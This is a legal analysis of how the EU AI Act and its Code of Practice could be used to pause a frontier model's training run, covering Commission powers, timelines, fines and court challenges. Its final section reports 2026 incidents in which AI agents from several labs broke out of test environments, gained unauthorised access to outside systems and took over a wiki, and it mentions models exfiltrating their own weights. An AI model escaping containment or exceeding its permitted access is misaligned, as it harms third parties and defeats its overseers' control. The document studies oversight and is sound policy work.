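The company is the first to decide whether its model's risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 it sets its own acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of model capability, and applies them to its own model. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. In an example framework by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), development likewise proceeds only when the company has judged the risk acceptable through its own process.

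The code divides responsibility inside the company. The head of research may be responsible for managing the risk, but another executive, such as a chief risk officer, must monitor it and cannot also run research or product development. A board committee or similar body oversees both. The code does not expressly give any of them the power to halt a training run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the way companies define and allocate these roles as the area most in need of clarification.

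Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies choose what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no one compels them to disclose these as decisions. That is slightly too strong for signatories, which must explain to the AI Office why they found the risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed with development. But this explanation is part of a model report, which the company need not submit until the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 more business days for the rest. The official who might have disagreed with B on day 40 may therefore read B's reasons only after the run is over.

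Companies are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they test for biological risks, so an official who thinks B's threshold is too lenient has no common standard for judging it.

The company's judgment does not bind the Commission, which can conclude that a provider has failed to mitigate a risk under Article 55 whatever the provider's own framework allows. But the Commission needs evidence, and B holds most of it during training.

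### Who has signed, and what follows for the rest

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise about development.

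Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not on the list. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who objected in July 2025 to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Measure 4.2 lends some support to this complaint, because Article 55 requires mitigation but does not mention halting development. The European Commission reports that Meta has since signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content. That code does not apply to training.

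A company that has not signed the code has the same duties under Articles 52 and 55 but must prove compliance differently. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission suggests that the company do a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's. It also warns that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for model access throughout the model's lifecycle.

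Meta would therefore have to explain how it handles unacceptable risk during training, but it has not promised under the code to stop training. The Commission could ask why Meta's framework has no equivalent of Measure 4.2. Meta could answer that it controls the risk in another way, and if that works, Article 55 requires nothing more.

### If the model never reaches the market

All these duties concern the training period, but they fall on a provider, and B becomes the provider of this model only by placing it on the market. If B cancels the release on day 80, it is unclear whether B ever had a duty to notify or to assess the risks.

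The Commission seems to think that a developer can have duties during training if it intends to place the model on the market. Its guidelines addressed companies that were training, or planning to train, a model in August 2025 "with a view to placing the model on the market". The Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks, although the models were unreleased. Its questions and answers also tell providers to notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", and elsewhere refer to models "to be placed on the EU market". Both statements fit this interpretation. The wording of Article 52 also supports it, because a duty to notify that a model *will* meet the threshold is of little use if no one can enforce it until after release.

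The opposing answer is that the duties depend on release. B becomes a provider, and must answer for what it failed to do during training, only if it places the model on the market. The Act's scope supports this answer. A comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that Article 2(1)(a) still covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" after this year's amendments. The exclusion of research models from the definition of a general-purpose model also supports it. So does the definition of systemic risk, which requires harm that can spread "across the value chain", because a model that nobody outside the company receives hardly has a value chain.

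In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, the memorandum behind his later commentary, Pistillo (2025) warns against confusing what a provider of a covered model owes before public release with whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Article 55 and the code address only the first question, so an official cannot use the code's references to "development" to bring A under the Act.

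In B's case, the Commission's answer is better, because otherwise the early deadline would have no effect during the period for which the legislators wrote it. But this answer makes B's duties depend on its intention, which B can change at any time. On day 20 it could declare the model an internal research project and claim that its duties had ended. The Commission would then have to prove from sales plans, customer contracts or statements to investors that B still meant to sell. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of this.

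### How a breach would come to light

The AI Act relies mainly on developers to report themselves. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they submit notifications, frameworks and incident reports to the AI Office through a platform called EU SEND. If a developer submits nothing, the Office has no file. The Commission may designate an unnotified model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider, but only once it learns that the model exists. The data centre's owner knows how many chips the developer rents but has no duty under the AI Act to report the number.

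Under the code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Such breaches include the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If B learned on day 40 that someone had stolen a checkpoint, it would have to report the theft by day 45. If B had never given notice of the run, the report would reveal both the run and the failure to notify.

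There are other ways to detect a breach once the model is released, but by then it is too late to stop the training run. Companies that build on the model can lodge a complaint under Article 89. Article 52(6) (reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX) obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a competitor could notice that B's new model is missing. The model report would also show what B knew during training and why it went ahead, at least if B is a signatory.

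Outside observers stationed at the companies could learn of problems sooner. The AI Office has sought expert advice on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories.

Until that happens, the most likely source during a run is an employee. The code gives employees little firm protection. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, but the code mentions not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks only as one example of a sign of such a culture. The EU's whistleblower directive, which is binding law, protects people who report infringements of the AI Act. An engineer at A would be in a weaker position, because the directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within its scope, and A's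 lawyers would argue that the Act does not cover the run.

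## What the Commission can order, and how fast

The AI Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, examine their models, request measures and impose fines. A lawyer could argue that the power to request measures covers a pause in training, at least for developer B. But the ordinary procedure would probably outlast the 90-day run, and B could challenge the legal basis of the urgent procedure.

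### One enforcer with two sets of powers

*Article 88* of the Act, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives the Commission alone the power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. A national authority worried about B's run can ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needs this for its own tasks under the Act, but it cannot use the Act against the model.

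The Digital Omnibus left Articles 88 to 94 and 101 as they were. It strengthened the AI Office considerably, but over AI *systems*. The final wording, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes the AI Office the only enforcer for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Over those systems it has powers that it lacks over the models inside them:

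| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over AI systems in the AI Office's remit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the product | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms | No express power | Yes |
| Require corrective action | By "request" | By decision |
| Impose daily penalties | No express power | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Fine a company for breaking binding commitments | Not listed | Yes |

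If A gives its engineers the day-30 checkpoint as a coding assistant, the AI Office could treat the assistant as a system in its remit, inspect A's offices and copy records. The corrective measures for systems, which the Omnibus takes from the EU's market surveillance regulation, include making a product inoperable. But the product here would be the assistant, and switching it off would not stop the main run. The AI Office would also need an infringement to correct, and few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary coding assistant.

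### From an alert to an evaluation

The procedure can start with the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of the members must support the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the enforcement rules. The Commission could also act without an alert, for example after a newspaper report or a tip from an employee.

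Next, the European Commission can request information under Article 91. The request can cover the documentation that a provider must keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. An official would want B's test results for each checkpoint, its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, and the cluster's security records. The Commission sets the deadline and can fine B for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer.

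The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice and the formal powers as something it may use if these are not enough. Companies probably disclose more in these talks than under threat of a fine, but B completes almost 8% of its run in each week of talks.

The AI Office can also examine the model itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it must first consult the AI Board. It may then evaluate the model to check compliance, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The second ground is faster to use because it does not require an unsatisfactory information request beforehand.

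*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July under mandates in Articles 92 and 101, sets out the details. Article 2 lets the Commission demand the same access that the provider's own employees have to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. With that access, officials could test B's latest checkpoint on day 40 instead of relying on B's description of it.

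In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026), who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, asked for guaranteed access to model versions without safety measures, since safeguards can hide what a model can do. The final regulation leaves this to each access decision. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training usually has few safeguards anyway, so evaluators would see B's model nearly without them.

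BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, objected to the draft's right to "modify" the state of a model, and argued that Article 92 is "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". The final text keeps the word, but only for changes made while interacting with the model, and it requires the access to suit the aims of the evaluation. BSA's reading of Article 92 is surely right, so officials with access to B's cluster could not lawfully use that access to pause the run.

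BSA also pointed out that providers often do not own the computers that host their models, as with B. BSA wanted a separate procedure for dealing with the owners, but the regulation contains none.

### Could "mitigation measures" include a pause?

After an evaluation, the Commission may request three kinds of measure under Article 93 "where necessary and appropriate". The article does not mention training.

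Article 93(1)(a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which require providers to document the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data, cooperate with the authorities and, if they are foreign, appoint a representative in the Union. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The omission may have been an oversight in 2024, but the legislators amended the Act this year without correcting it, so a court is unlikely to read Article 55 into the text.

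Copyright rules could give the Commission a limited way to interrupt training. If B were training on works whose owners had validly opted out, the Commission could request that B remove them, and B might have to pause the run to do so. But B could resume once it had removed them, however dangerous the model was.

Article 93(1)(b), the more promising basis, covers "mitigation measures" if an evaluation has produced a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. The Act does not define mitigation measures, but a pause that keeps a dangerous capability from growing is one in the ordinary sense of the term. Article 55 also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission takes the view that this duty starts with pre-training. Someone could steal the weights during training, before there is anything to recall from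 the market. If mitigation measures could never affect training, the Commission could request little then. The Court of Justice generally prefers interpretations that make a rule effective, which helps the Commission.

B would reply that Article 93(1)(c) expressly names the drastic measures: restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it. The legislators could have added a halt to training there if they had wanted one. This argument is weaker than it looks because, of the two provisions, only Article 93(1)(b) requires an evaluation. They can therefore overlap without making either superfluous, and the list in (c) need not limit what the Commission can order under (b).

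The Act's scope gives B a better argument. The model rules concern models placed on the market, and the Act excludes research before that point. It would be odd if a general phrase about mitigation gave the Commission control over work that the legislators had deliberately excluded. The Charter also makes the Commission's position harder, since a company must be able to foresee from the law that an authority may restrict its business in this way. Proportionality further limits what the Commission can request. If B can deal with the threat of theft by securing its cluster, the Commission cannot insist on a halt.

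Article 93(1)(b) could support a short pause with a clear end, such as "no further training until an independent test confirms that the stolen credentials no longer work". The pause would have to concern a model that Developer B intends to sell. An open-ended halt ordered because the model is becoming too capable would probably fail. Developer A could respond to any request by arguing that it is not a provider, and the Commission would have to win that dispute before the meaning of "mitigation" mattered.

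### What makes a request enforceable

A request under Article 93 is binding in practice, even though the word "request" suggests that the provider may decline and the article does not say it must obey. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. The Future of Life Institute adds that a refusal could also breach the general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3).

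However, if B ignores a request to pause training, the Commission can only begin the procedure for a fine. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national authorities can enforce a Commission decision directly against a company only if the decision imposes a payment, which a request to pause training does not.

The Commission may do better to negotiate a pause than to request one. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, and B may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision under Article 93(3). Because a company may promise more than an authority could demand, B could offer to suspend training until an evaluation was complete, and nobody would need to settle whether "mitigation measures" include a pause. B might well offer this if the alternative were a ban on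 selling the model.

Article 101 does not list the breach of a binding commitment among the grounds for a fine, whereas the new rules on AI systems do. If B resumed training early, the Commission could reopen the case under the implementing regulation. To be safe, the Commission should also formally request the measure B committed to, because failure to comply with a request is clearly a ground for a fine.

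### Interim measures and the word "including"

The European Commission also gave itself the power, in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, to order interim measures against a provider before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. These measures include preventing a model from being made available on the market, which is the only example the article gives.

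Uuk reads "including" to mean that the list is open. That reading is linguistically correct, and a suspension of training is an interim measure in the ordinary sense, since B can resume from a checkpoint. But Uuk addressed models already on the market, and neither Uuk nor the responses from BSA and the technology trade association CCIA Europe discussed training. An official who orders a training pause under Article 5(3) would therefore rely on an argument that none of the three tested.

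The need for an infringement is also a hurdle. Theft of a checkpoint is not in itself an infringement by B, although poor protection of the weights may be. Failing to notify the run would be an infringement, but the obvious remedy is a notification, and B would argue that halting the run goes far beyond that.

A more serious problem is whether the Commission could create the power at all. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that Article 5(3) should be removed because an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. According to CCIA Europe, the Act and the market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only for AI systems. The Commission kept the article.

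EU case law gives CCIA Europe considerable support. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission adopt implementing acts so that member states and companies apply a law under uniform conditions. In a 2014 judgment about the job-search network EURES, the Court of Justice held that such an act may add detail but may not supplement or amend the law, even on minor points. Only the legislators may decide the "essential elements" of a subject. In 2012 the Court annulled a Council decision on sea patrols because it gave border guards powers to stop and search ships. The Court held that powers that interfere so strongly with fundamental rights required a political choice by the legislators. A power to shut down a company's main project is less intrusive than a power to detain people, but it also restricts a Charter right.

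The regulation rests on two narrow mandates. Article 92(6) covers arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) covers arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that the Commission issues *before* such proceedings fits neither mandate well. The regulation's recitals mention only that the Commission may investigate and "request measures" before it opens proceedings, and do not explain the power to issue such an order.

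In the Digital Omnibus, the legislators gave the AI Office power to inspect companies and impose daily penalties over AI systems, and they wrote the rules for those powers into the AI Act itself. The recitals, which the Council of the European Union reproduces, refer to the need to specify "certain essential elements" of those powers. A court could ask why the legislators did not specify the power to issue emergency orders over models in as much detail.

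The Commission's best precedent comes from competition law. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice allowed it to adopt interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because the power to end infringements would otherwise have been ineffective. The Court limited the use of interim measures in *Ford* (1984), when it annulled an order requiring Ford to resume supplying right-hand-drive cars to German dealers because the Commission could not have included that requirement in its final decision in that case.

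If a court applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, it could uphold Article 5(3) as a faster way to keep a model off the market, because Article 93(1)(c) already lets the Commission do that. A training suspension would be much harder to defend. The Act allows it, if at all, only as a mitigation measure after an evaluation, and an urgent order would skip the evaluation. A court would be more likely to strike the power down if the Commission read "including" more broadly.

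CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) does not give companies a hearing, but that objection is weaker because Article 94 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*) extends the procedural rights in the market surveillance regulation to providers of general-purpose models. An implementing regulation cannot remove those rights by omitting them. Companies normally get at least ten working days to comment before the authority takes a measure. In an urgent case the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

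The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, so an official who opens a case first may lose that option. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to drop it, without success. Article 101 also does not list the breach of an interim measure as a ground for a fine. To fine B for such a breach, the Commission would have to argue that B had broken the duty to cooperate, or that the order was also a request under Article 93.

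### The procedure against the 90-day run

The timetable below follows a formal case against B with no informal talks. It assumes B estimates its compute on day 0 and that the scientific panel reacts within a week of the notification. The law sets only some of the periods. The rest are estimates, most of them optimistic.

| Step | Time needed | Fixed or estimated | Day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| B notifies the run | Up to two weeks | Fixed | 14 |
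| The panel adopts an alert | Six days | Estimated | 20 |
| The AI Office decides whether to act | Up to two weeks | Fixed | 34 |
| B answers an information request | Two weeks | Estimated (the Commission sets the deadline) | 48 |
| The Commission consults the Board and demands access | Ten days | Estimated | 58 |
| Experts evaluate the model | Three weeks | Estimated | 79 |
| B comments on the proposed measure | At least ten working days | Fixed, except in urgent cases | 93 |
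| B refuses, and the Commission sends preliminary findings | Three weeks | Estimated | 114 |
| B responds to the findings | At least 21 days | Fixed | 135 |
| The Commission decides on a fine | Two months | Estimated | About 195 |

The request to pause would arrive three days after the run ended. B could cause further delay by asking for more time, which the Commission may grant if B gives good reasons and the delay would not harm the investigation.

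The Commission could act faster. If it investigates systemic risk, it can skip the information request, which brings the measure forward to day 79. In an urgent case it could also postpone the hearing, and the request for the measure would then reach B on day 65. If the AI Office also decided on the alert the same day, B would receive the request on day 51, when the run had completed 57% of its compute. The Commission could not move much faster under Article 93(1)(b) without shortening the three-week evaluation, which already leaves little time to examine a frontier model.

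The Commission can order an interim measure without first doing an evaluation. In the example of the stolen checkpoint, B reports the theft on day 45. If the Commission then took ten days to establish that B's security was probably inadequate, it could issue the order on day 55. B would already have weights trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the order would stop the remaining 39% of the run.

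Ten days is a guess, and a recent competition case suggests it may be far too low. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the Commission sent its objections in February 2026, added to them in April and ordered interim measures on 9 June. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* reports that Meta then had five working days to comply. The order came about six months after the investigation opened, twice the length of the example run, even though competition law gives the Commission an express power to adopt interim measures.

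The Meta case is not an entirely fair comparison, because it turned on contested questions about market power and Meta changed its policy halfway through. The theft of a dangerous model would give officials in Brussels more reason to hurry. But *A rare show of force*, by the law firm Houthoff, says the Commission uses interim measures sparingly in competition law, a field it knows well. It will probably hesitate to use a doubtful power in a new field.

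### Would the fine make B stop?

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. If A had no revenue and a court nevertheless treated it as a provider, its maximum fine would be €15 million. That is about the price of 16 days of computing, or 17% of the cost of an €86 million run.

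B has more to lose, because its turnover of €10 billion makes its maximum fine €300 million, three and a half times the cost of the run. By day 60, however, B has spent two thirds of its budget and needs only another €29 million to finish. If it expects a profit of €1 billion from the model, it would be rational to finish the run even if the maximum fine were certain. The maximum is far from certain, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The maximum is also based on last year's turnover, which favours a fast-growing company. If B's turnover had quadrupled since then, €300 million would be only 0.75% of its current turnover.

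Daily penalties would put more pressure on B. Article 101 of the Act refers to "periodic penalty payments", and the implementing regulation sets limitation periods for them. But as Uuk pointed out during the consultation, neither gives the grounds or procedure for imposing them, or a maximum amount. The final regulation did not fill this gap, and probably could not have under the case law on essential elements. If the ceiling for AI systems applied to B's model, the penalty could reach about €1.4 million a day, more than B pays per day for its chips.

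The procedure also gives B time. The Commission must send B its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The March draft set a minimum of 14 days (PPC Land, 2026), and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. B must reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent officer to settle procedural disputes, as in competition cases, but the final text provides neither. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose the fine, and longer if it keeps investigating, so B cannot avoid the fine by finishing the run first.

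B is likely to care more about the threat of losing the European market than about the fine. The Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's release without first evaluating the model. On the timetable above, it could do so on day 48, after the AI Office's decision and a ten-day hearing. B would then have to decide whether to spend another €40 million on a model it might not be able to sell in the Union. If B earns most of its money outside the Union, it may well continue training.

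### What the courts could delay or undo

B can ask the General Court, the lower of the Union's two main courts, to annul a decision that binds it. B could probably challenge a measure even if it is called a "request". Since the *IBM* judgment of 1981, the Court of Justice has looked at whether an act changes the company's legal position, and a request that B can be fined for ignoring seems to change it. B would normally have two months and ten days to bring its case.

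Bringing the case does not suspend the measure. To suspend it, B would have to apply separately to the court's president, who can act within days if necessary. B must show that its case has some merit, that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Its case on the merits would be good, given the doubts about Article 5(3). Irreparable harm is harder to prove. B would pay about €960,000 a day for idle chips, but courts usually regard financial loss as reparable, and B could resume training from a checkpoint. B might argue that a delay of several months would make it lose its place in the market for good, but the president would want evidence.

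The president would be more likely to suspend an order to delete the weights than an order to pause training, because no later judgment could restore deleted weights. An official should therefore ask for a pause and secure storage of the checkpoints.

A full judgment usually takes more than a year. The deadline for challenging the implementing regulation directly passed in October 2026, but Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows B to contest the regulation's validity when challenging an order based on it. If B wins, the Commission must undo the order and may have to pay damages, but only if its breach of the law was sufficiently serious. The court can annul, reduce or increase a fine.

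The same rules apply to a demand for access to the model. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticised the draft because companies could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The final text still provides no procedure for doing so. While it waited for the court to rule, B would have to open its cluster to the evaluators or risk a fine, unless the court's president suspended the demand.

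## The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission has questioned both companies and may open formal proceedings. The obvious defence is that the AI Act does not cover work on a model before release. Although this case concerns testing, a developer would use the same defence against an order to halt training.

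### From disclosure to possible proceedings

OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a security test. Anthropic said the same month that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, in tests that should have kept them away from real systems. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, gives both accounts. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

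The Commission used its new enforcement powers within a month. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed this on 1 September without naming the companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

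Accounts differ on who received which questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), citing the news site Euractiv, says that only selected developers of the most advanced models received the security questions, while more than 30 companies separately received the copyright questions. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that more than 30 companies received the safety questions and that the copyright questions came later. Euractiv's version is more plausible, because only providers of models with systemic risk have security duties under the Act. Virkkunen also said on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’*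 (Constantin, 2026).

In either version, these were general questions to the industry about protecting models from theft by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The summer's incidents had made that question topical, but the requests were not an investigation of those incidents.

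The questions about the incidents themselves came in October. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. On 14 October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests after it judged that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

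In the Dublin speech, Virkkunen named no company and listed the same topics as in August: security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny nevertheless treats the speech as the announcement of these requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gave better confirmation on 25 November. It reported that, since the October meeting, the panel had contributed questions to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents".

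| Subject of the requests | When sent | Recipients | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Late August | Probably selected developers of the most advanced models | Protection of models, external evaluation, monitoring after release |
| Copyright | Late August or soon after | More than 30 companies | Copyright compliance, summaries of training data |
| The incidents | October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Every breach of containment, any effect on the EU, changes to risk assessment and security |

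On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described the proceedings as in preparation on 6 December. Any fine would fall under the 3% ceiling; the 7% ceiling that Reuters mentioned in October is for banned AI practices.

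This is slow compared with a training run. If the example run had started on 26 August, when news of the first requests broke, it would have finished on 24 November, before the Commission had opened a case. The timetable for developer B allowed two weeks for the company to answer and no time for reading the answer. In practice, the Commission was still assessing the October replies seven weeks after Euronews reported the requests. Staffing may be part of the reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission might move faster in an emergency, but it has not yet shown that it can.

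### Does an escape end the research exclusion?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Euronews reported that both incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. Scannell thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped from a test.

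A Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

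The comparison conveys the danger well but does little to support the legal argument, because a virus that leaks from a laboratory has not been placed on the market as a medicine. The Act's scope depends on supply or use, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by breaking into it. An effect on the market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but it does not bring a model within the Act's scope under Article 2(1).

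The Commission could instead argue that the agents' contact with real systems turned the exercise into testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover. But such testing must serve the system's intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to leave the test environment. Even if the companies lost the exclusion, the Commission would still have to show that Article 2(1) covers them.

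### Or a failure of risk assessment?

Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a different theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission repeated to Soares its view that the duty to mitigate systemic risks begins with pre-training, and named loss of control as one of those risks. Virkkunen likewise told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

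This theory is stronger if the company has since released the tested model or a later version of it in the Union. The Commission can then argue that this is one model with one lifecycle, and that its provider had to assess the risks of development too. The company would reply that the test was lawful research at the time and that a later release cannot change that.

The Commission has a good argument even if the tested model never went on sale and the Act does not cover the test. Both companies sell other models in the Union and must manage the risks of those models properly. An escape during excluded research can be evidence that they don't. Similarly, if a car maker's prototype has a brake failure, an inspector may reasonably ask whether the models on sale have the same brakes. The October questions fit this approach because they are about what the companies have changed in their risk assessment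 and security practices.

The Commission would still need to link the failure to a model on the market. A company could argue that its released models run with different safeguards, or are less capable than the ones that escaped. It could also deny that the incident reveals a systemic risk, which by definition must have a significant impact on the Union market. The Commission asked both companies whether the incidents had affected the EU. An effect may be harder to show in Anthropic's case, unless one of the three organisations is in the EU or has customers there.

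Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about what the AI Office may do while a company is still testing a model. He compared this to a problem in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer may argue in its defence that it never meant to release the product. He asked whether an AI company need only say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The risk-assessment theory requires regulators to examine the company's precautions, because a duty to mitigate risk concerns what the company did, whatever it wanted.

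### Incidents that companies must report

The Commission could also base a case on a failure to report incidents without undue delay, as Article 55 requires. Soares says that the Act required OpenAI to report an incident in May, and that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not do so. In that incident, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software components.

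The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another incident from the spring, which OpenAI did report. Its agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. OpenAI may have filed the report only as a precaution, so the filing does not prove that it thinks the Act covers such incidents. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it in time.

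Timing would complicate a fine for any of these incidents. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but Article 101, which allows fines, has applied only since 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed the break-ins. The procedural rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 49 of the Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and the Court of Justice has applied this principle to competition fines. The companies could therefore argue that no fine applied in July. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after 2 August, such as an unfiled report or an unfixed weakness.

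### What the result would mean for a training run

If the companies won on the research exclusion, the Commission would find it much harder to intervene in B's run. Article 2(8) lists research, testing and development together, so a court that applied the exclusion to a test that ended in a break-in could hardly deny it to ordinary pre-training. The Commission would probably have to wait until B released the model to enforce anything.

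Winning on the escape theory would help the Commission little more. The Act would then apply when a model escaped and affected the market, and most training runs never reach that point. B's lawyers would also quote the official's remark that the Commission does not enforce in the testing phase. An anonymous remark does not bind the Commission, but this one is hard to reconcile with stopping a run on a sealed cluster.

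The risk-assessment theory would help an official most. It would support the view that developer B has enforceable duties from the first day of training. The Commission could then use poor containment as a reason to evaluate the model while the run continued. The theory would not help against developer A, which has no model on the market.

Even then, a finding of infringement would not stop the run. It would establish that the company had broken a duty, and the penalty would be a fine. Any measure under Article 93 would have to fit the failure, and the natural remedy for an escape is better containment. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the Commission might restrict a model's internet access until the provider had dealt with the safety problems. B could comply and keep training, since pre-training mostly uses data the developer has already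 collected.

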